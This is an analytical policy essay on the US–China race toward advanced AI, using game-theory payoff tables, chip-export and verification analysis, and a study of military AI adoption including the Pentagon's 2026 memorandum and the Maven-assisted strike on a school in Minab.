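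Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, modelled partly on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026)). Federal law requires most stockbrokers to belong to that organisation, and a government commission supervises it. An AI body with the same legal backing could replace fifty sets of state rules with one. If membership were voluntary, a company could resign as soon as a test threatened to delay its next release. The ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would not have put a national standard in their place.

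## Rivalry between the United States and China

A strict American law could bind every developer in the United States but none in China. People who oppose restraint often rest their case on that fact: if we stop, they will not. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone can build AGI soon. (Factual)
2. The first country to control AGI will gain a decisive advantage over all the others. (Factual)
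3. China is racing to build AGI and will keep racing whatever the United States does. (Factual)
4. Racing would add little to the dangers that the United States already faces. (Factual)
5. It would be much worse for China to hold the advantage than for the United States to hold it. (Partly a judgement of value)
6. The United States should therefore race.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify most of these premises as the assumptions behind racing. They define a decisive advantage as enough power to dominate the world. The argument also depends on the claim, often unstated, that racing adds little danger, because otherwise a country might lose more from an accident than from coming second. A Chinese official who held the same beliefs with the countries reversed could use the same argument against the United States.

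### How the answer depends on the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to safety. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm they expect from misuse, loss of control or war.

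Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. If both countries hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If only one races, it can expect 84 − c and the other can expect 36 − c. If both race, each can expect 60 − c.

The first table shows the payoffs when the danger is small, with c = 10. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
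| United States races | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, since it gets 74 rather than 60 if China holds back, and 50 rather than 26 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 50, although both could have had 60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As in Gan's model of competing companies, a promise to hold back would not last, even if the two sides trusted each other completely.

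In the second table the danger is larger, with c = 40.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| United States races | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

Now a country that races against a restrained rival cuts its payoff from 60 to 44, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 20 by racing, rather than −4 by holding back. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted to chase a hare if he doubts the others will stay.

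One game turns into the other when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here. That is the expected reward a country gains by being the only one to race. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is its better choice when q is above 24/c. This threshold is 80% when c is 30, 60% when c is 40 and 24% when c is 100. So the more dangerous both countries believe a race to be, the less confident each needs to be that the other will hold back.

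Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that competition over superintelligence fits the stag hunt. They reason that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the technology, and damage to liberal democracy. Anyone who accepts the military advantage as a reason to race should therefore also accept a high c.

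Two simplifications in the RAND model could change its answer. The first is that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer added more than 24 points to the danger, each country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. The second is that both governments agree about the danger. If Washington put c at 40 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would race, and Washington, expecting this, would race too.

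In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in any given year, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait. Restraint can then be stable even in the low-danger case, if careful development earns enough more than racing in the meantime. It must earn about 1.6 points a year more if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and 14 points more if the chance is 50%. This suggests that governments will find it harder to agree on restraint as AGI seems closer, unless they also come to see it as more dangerous.

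### The case for racing

The American government describes AI development as a race. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) quotes the plan's comparison with the space race. The comparison leaves out the danger that unsafe AI poses to both countries, since a failed Moon landing would have killed only the crew.

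*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which opposes racing, traces one argument for it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that a clear imbalance of power prevents war because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. On this view, a country that loses its lead because of safety checks becomes vulnerable. In a Harvard student debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending American policy argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk of all and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later.

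Some people also defend racing on safety grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced officials in Washington, argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up part of it by slowing down at the most dangerous moment. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Other supporters add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

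Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on many things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and then either accept American terms or lose its government without intolerable harm. The United States would also have to be willing to give up its lead for the sake of safety, and not use a monopoly on superintelligence to set up a dictatorship at home. When Trump cancelled the signing of the testing order in May 2026, he spoke of protecting the American lead, which suggests that he would be reluctant to give it up.

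Security experts disagree about whether developing AGI faster would be stabilising. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes one essay arguing that it could strengthen strategic stability and another arguing that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

### What the winner would get

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that had only today's models, but not one whose models were a few months behind. The leader would therefore need a large lead, which rivals can prevent in several ways. They can train on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the models, since no leading company can yet keep out a determined state. If they fear that they are about to lose permanently, they can sabotage or bomb data centres.

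A common answer is that AI which improves itself could give one country a wide lead before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this might happen, but point out that such speed would also make the people in charge more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case the lead would be of no use to their country.

They also argue that solving alignment would not make a race safe. An obedient system could still help a small group seize power, or frighten a rival into a preventive war. Dealing with those dangers would require laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create. Much of current safety research consists of tests that show when a model is too dangerous to develop further, and such tests achieve little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

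Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the effect of these points with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country initially scores 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The added dangers lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

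That is correct only in the strict sense. In the revised table, if its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. The argument for restraint therefore needs a further assumption, such as extra benefits from cooperation that would raise the payoff for mutual restraint above 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such benefits. They also argue that a country's choice affects its rival's, because a government that sees the other side racing is more likely to conclude that it must race too. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

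The danger of war is hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either government would attack the other's data centres. Both have nuclear weapons, and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. And the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Either government might take a similar risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

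### Is China racing to superhuman AI?

Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing little in frontier models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models had open weights. The open weights are probably the best evidence against a race, because a government that expected AGI to decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its companies give their best models away.

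China's published plans also suggest more interest in using AI than in reaching superhuman AI first. In August 2025, its cabinet set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States is more focused on frontier models and China perhaps on spreading them through the economy.

Some evidence suggests that China is also pursuing highly advanced AI. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. China has also begun to guard its technology more closely. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that in October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with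 an exemption for technology already public through open-source releases. A secret state programme would leave few public traces, so the lack of public evidence for one is only weak evidence that none exists.

On balance, Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and there is little public sign of a crash programme by the Chinese state. Those companies would very probably keep improving their models if American companies paused, which gives an American company reason to worry about its customers. But the argument for racing depends on the Chinese government refusing a limit that applied to both countries, and this evidence does not show that it would.

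Preparing for a race could also create one. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A Chinese planner who read that recommendation would have a reason to propose a similar programme.

### Computing power and chip controls

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts for computing.

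China seems to be held back more by a shortage of chips than by a shortage of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of Chinese power supply that could help to narrow the gap. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they blame American export controls for much of its difficulty in catching up. Huawei is especially short of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

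These figures overstate the gap between the two countries' developers, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Chinese companies will have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names three American sources of Chinese progress: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. He reports that Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November, and he estimates that the American lead has grown from three to six months to nine and is still growing. One of these measures, described by the law firm Morrison Foerster, has since November 19 required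 licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

American policy has been inconsistent. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it does not always act as if it were in a race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In practice, both governments have obstructed the trade. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Chinese buyers may use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so a company that followed both rules could not use the chips anywhere.

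The chip shortage is much better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants, because a country that was racing but could not buy chips would look much like one that was not racing. The shortage does weaken the claim that the United States cannot risk slowing down. Suppose that, because it is ahead, the United States would win 90% of the time if both countries raced and 80% of the time if only China did. With the payoffs used earlier, it would lose 8 points by holding back, instead of 24. It would do better to hold back alone if its own racing added more than 8 points to the danger.

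Keeping a rival behind can make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose whether to use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky version unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is slightly behind uses it anyway, because taking the risk is its best chance of winning. If that state catches up, the risk to both states falls. Chip controls could therefore make a race safer if they put China too far behind to compete, but more dangerous if they leave it close behind and resentful. The second outcome seems more likely, because the best Chinese models are some months behind.

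### What inspectors could check

In a stag hunt, each government will hold back only if it has good reason to think the other is doing the same. Epoch AI's study of Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn, without permission, from satellite images, the size of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the known efficiency of Huawei's chips. A government with spy satellites and informants could presumably learn more.

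| What a treaty might limit | How inspectors could check | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling advanced chips | Monitor the few factories that can make them, and follow serial numbers | Smuggled chips and old stockpiles |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power supply, cooling equipment | Many small sites that share the work |
| Large training runs | Visits, computer logs, monitoring devices on the chips | Training disguised as ordinary service to customers |
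| Research on better methods | Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost everything, since the results fit on a laptop |
| Copies of a finished model | Very little | A copied or stolen file |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. Hardware limits would also weaken as training became cheaper, and Rendall and colleagues expect people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available machines.

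Imperfect inspections can still be useful. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50% chance that China is keeping an agreement, and will hold back only if it is at least 60% confident. If an inspection that catches four cheaters out of five, with no false accusations, finds no violation, US confidence rises to 83%. If the inspection catches only one cheater in five, confidence rises to 56%, which is not enough.

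The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a country can violate a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositary governments. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

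In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued for years over whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the United States had given up such weapons. If that view was typical, the Soviet side continued its programme in the belief that the United States was doing the same.

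AI resembles biology in that the same equipment can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes, and aerial images of a data centre, like those of a vaccine plant, don't show which. But the largest AI training runs need a power station's worth of electricity, which makes them harder to hide than the work of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. An agreement that limited only those runs would be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention, but a ban on dangerous AI research would be about as hard to verify as the Convention.

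Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they worry that missiles might be the only threat left as projects become harder to hack. A government could then fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was inside.

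### Cooperation that needs less trust

A government can share safety research even with a rival it distrusts, because it gains nothing if that rival loses control of a powerful system. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Stafford and colleagues also warn that safer technology can tempt states to take more risk. Suppose a state has a new military AI system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster and an older, weaker one with a 5% chance. It thinks 20% is too high, so it uses the old one. If researchers then cut the new system's risk to 12%, and the state finds that acceptable and switches to it, the risk to everyone rises from 5% to 12%. Cutting it to 4% would have made everyone safer. This problem arises only when states are holding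 back their riskiest systems. If they are already using them, any improvement helps. The warning supports combining shared research with limits on use, but it is a weak reason to keep safety methods secret.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another kind of bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact enforces itself because each side would lose by breaking it, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. Current American policy is at odds with such a pact. The White House plan aims to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation" and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, presumably including any that might one day carry out inspections.

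### The talks of autumn 2026

Despite their rivalry, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it doesn't require either side to slow its AI development.

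Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

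The public record therefore contains a general Chinese statement about human control and an American official's spoken description of a military pledge. An earlier, narrower promise was better documented. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written summary of the meeting.

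Even a written promise of human control could leave unclear whether a person must approve each attack, be able to switch a system off, or only give the original order. A government could also keep such a promise while building superhuman AI as fast as possible, if it believed it would stay in charge. Neither leader's announcement dealt with the speed of development or offered the other side a way to check compliance.

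On November 30 Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement that his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, which includes China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, and none of its four subjects is a limit on what anyone may build. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law.

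## Why armed forces press for fast and lightly restricted AI

Armed forces find it hard to keep AI under human control because the person supervising a weapon in combat is often the slowest part of the system and the easiest for an enemy to cut off. This gives them reasons to automate that are unrelated to AGI.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Few weapons in use fully fit this definition. More often, armies automate one part of an attack at a time, and each step may remove a chance for somebody to notice a mistake.

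### What combat rewards

Jamming is the most immediate pressure in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video sent over a radio link, and if the enemy jams the link, the drone crashes or misses. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause.

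Software can finish the attack when the drone loses its link to the pilot. The pilot marks a target, and the drone follows its image for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated in March 2025 that automating this stage raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The pilot still chooses the target, but once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack in its last seconds, when the camera may be close enough to show that the target is an ambulance.

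Some drones can carry out more of a mission without a link to their operator. Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones on June 1, 2025, and said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route to their assigned targets.

Armies can also counter jamming without automation. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, which gives commanders a reason to prefer software for longer attacks.

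Even with a perfect link, air defence crews may not have enough time. A missile that approaches at 800 metres a second and first appears on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in 25 seconds. In automatic mode, the American Patriot system fires without approval unless an operator stops it. Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023 and reported shooting down six fast Kinzhal missiles on the night of May 16.

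Limiting human control to a veto is easier to defend when the target is a missile, because a false alarm usually wastes only an interceptor. But Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the crews' training had taught them to trust the software.

Using more drones also takes more pilots, since one pilot normally flies one drone. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and its air force counted 810 Russian drones in one night that September. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets several drones coordinate when each will strike, without a person setting the timing. An officer told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that three people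 could do work that would otherwise take nine. A supervisor can still approve every attack, but if ten drones find targets in the same minute, the supervisor has an average of six seconds to decide on each one.

Each side also expects the other to automate. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. In 2023, the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 24 months to offset China's larger forces. Such expectations make it harder to hold a weapon back until it has passed its tests, because the enemy may not hold back its own.

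So far, these pressures seem to have taken away people's chance to call off an attack more often than their choice of target. Livingstone (2026) interviewed Ukrainian drone makers for the *Military Times* article *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. One of them said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because of camouflage, according to a copy of the article on an Argentine defence university's website (UNDEF, *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*). Every Ukrainian company that spoke to the newspaper said it left the final strike decision to a person. Companies have an obvious reason to say this, but the weakness of the software makes it believable. That weakness also suggests that they may stop leaving the decision to a person once the software improves.

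### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

The American government has turned some of these pressures into orders. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three issued that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains to contractors how the three fit together. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, argued that the department had long used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

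Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told the department to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. If he used the word as AI researchers do, he accepted some misalignment in exchange for speed. But the passage is about how quickly projects move, so he may have meant agreement among the department's own offices.

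On either reading of his sentence, Hegseth decides the trade-off before anyone has examined a particular system. His answer is the same for a program that drafts emails and one that helps to plan attacks. In RAND's model of two racing countries, by contrast, the best choice depends on how large the danger is.

The memorandum also requires managers to report monthly on how fast their projects deploy AI, and officials will rank the projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The public text sets no measure for errors or accidents, though the classified annexes might. A manager who delays a system to investigate a fault will look slow in the next report, and the report cannot show any accident the delay prevented.

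Hegseth also ordered the department to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. His motive was reasonable, since a year-old model is much weaker and may have flaws that its developer has since fixed. But the military needs to know things that a company's own tests may not cover, such as how the model handles secret data, works with targeting software and responds when an enemy tries to deceive it.

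A month is short for that work, especially if a developer releases several models in two months, as Google DeepMind did in the autumn. If the military's testers could also use the 30 days before release allowed under June's voluntary process, they would have about 60 days, still fewer than in the draft order that Trump rejected.

The memorandum treats testing mainly as an obstacle. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. This could be useful if, for example, three offices were repeating the same security check. The board cannot waive Congress's requirement that major weapons programmes undergo realistic tests before full production.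 But many of the rules written specifically for AI, including those on autonomous weapons, are departmental policy, so the board appears able to waive them.

The order on contracts removes a check from outside the department. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that a supplier's own policies could not restrict legal military uses. The argument for this is that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its soldiers fight. But the law is a weak substitute for a supplier's caution about reliability, because using a model for a task it does badly may be legal, and its developer may be the first to know about the problem. Anthropic refused the term for two kinds of use, which led to an open dispute.

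The Pentagon had already cut the office best placed to object. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. He argued that the office duplicated work and did things no statute required.

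The army, navy and air force still test their own weapons, but they also want those weapons, whereas the office reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. With half the staff, the office must examine fewer programmes or examine them less closely. The 30-day rule adds to the work because each new model may behave differently from the one testers have just examined.

### Maven and the school at Minab

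Seven weeks after the memorandum, the United States went to war with Iran and used AI extensively to help select targets. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Commanders can use it to rank targets, choose a unit and weapon for each, and produce a new list within minutes of an attack. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

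American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared lists in advance and many people worked at once, so this average doesn't show how much attention each target got. But preparing target lists once took hours, and with Maven it took minutes, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

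On the morning of February 28, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 children and 14 adults, and a local prosecutor later gave a total of 156.

There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. A preliminary military inquiry concluded this in March, and video showed a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base. No country in the war other than the United States is known to have Tomahawks. Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March, and the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

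The basic mistake was fairly clearly the use of outdated records. American databases still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, a 2018 satellite image showed playground markings, and the school had its own website. Torpey reports that an analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

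How much Maven contributed is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with its old label, and that Maven then listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected the software to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven, did not directly create targets (The New York Times, 2026).

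CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. This account and Bloomberg's, in which people trusted a program to raise an alarm, could both be true if they concern different programs or different people.

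Under either account, too few people checked the target. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated images are common in military operations and that the first intelligence on a target should be only a starting point. But the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had lost about 90% of their staff across the department, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. At ten minutes per target, one person would need 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need about 17.

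AI therefore probably did not supply the false information, but it helped commanders attack faster than their remaining staff could correct that information. People decided to cut those staff and to demand an overwhelming first day. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person also made the final decision to strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). If so, the strike met the usual demand for a human decision, but this did not protect the school.

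A full official account might settle some of this. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026)). The Pentagon had still not published them by late October. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target.

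Torpey also describes an error that more clearly came from a chatbot. It gave a special operations analyst false information that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and the American military nearly boarded the ship.

### Why arms control has lagged

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. They have also held summits on military AI more generally, but the largest powers have become less willing to sign even non-binding statements.

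| Date | Meeting | Result | Major powers that stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First summit on military AI, The Hague | About 60 states endorsed a call for responsible use | Russia |
| September 2024 | Second summit, Seoul | About 60 states endorsed a non-binding blueprint | China, Russia |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly | Voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons | Russia |
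| February 2026 | Third summit, A Coruña | 35 of the 85 states present signed 20 non-binding principles | United States, China |
| November 2026 | UN weapons conference, Geneva | Further talks to develop rules within two years | United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules |

In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a modest set of principles covering human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

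A Russian dispute over observers' rights disrupted the start of the November conference (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross also urged states to act (*Autonomous weapons* (2026)). The final text promised more talks but left open whether the rules would be binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse (The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026)).

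The conference works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that a hundred others support. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the governments most reluctant to accept limits are also those that have the technology. The others could write a treaty without them, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. That ban saved many lives even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack, which suggests that such treaties weaken as the danger of war grows.

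Inspections would also be harder than for most weapons. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look the same as one that attacks by itself, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check that a drone needs a pilot's approval, they would have to read its code and know that nobody would change it afterwards. Some limits are easier to check, such as a ban on weapons designed to hunt people, or a rule that automatic systems may fire only at missiles and drones.

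### Reasons to expect caution

Commanders have their own reason to want reliable weapons, because a weapon that fails can get their soldiers killed. During the Second World War, American submarine crews complained that their torpedoes ran too deep, but the navy's weapons bureau did not believe them. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who wanted more testing than the bureau's experts did, had a crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net to measure how deep they ran.

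This is a good reason to doubt that armed forces will accept AI that plainly does not work. But Lockwood's crews could see their torpedoes miss. A unit that hits the wrong building may never find out, and the people who suffer are on the other side. A commander may also rationally accept a drone that fails half the time if it is cheap enough. And reliability in ordinary use is weak evidence of how often rare failures will occur, or of how a capable AI system would behave in untested circumstances.

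The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023, already requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

The directive is a safeguard, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise the required judgement when deciding to release a weapon in a certain area. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military needs. Hegseth's memorandum also ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with its demand for speed.

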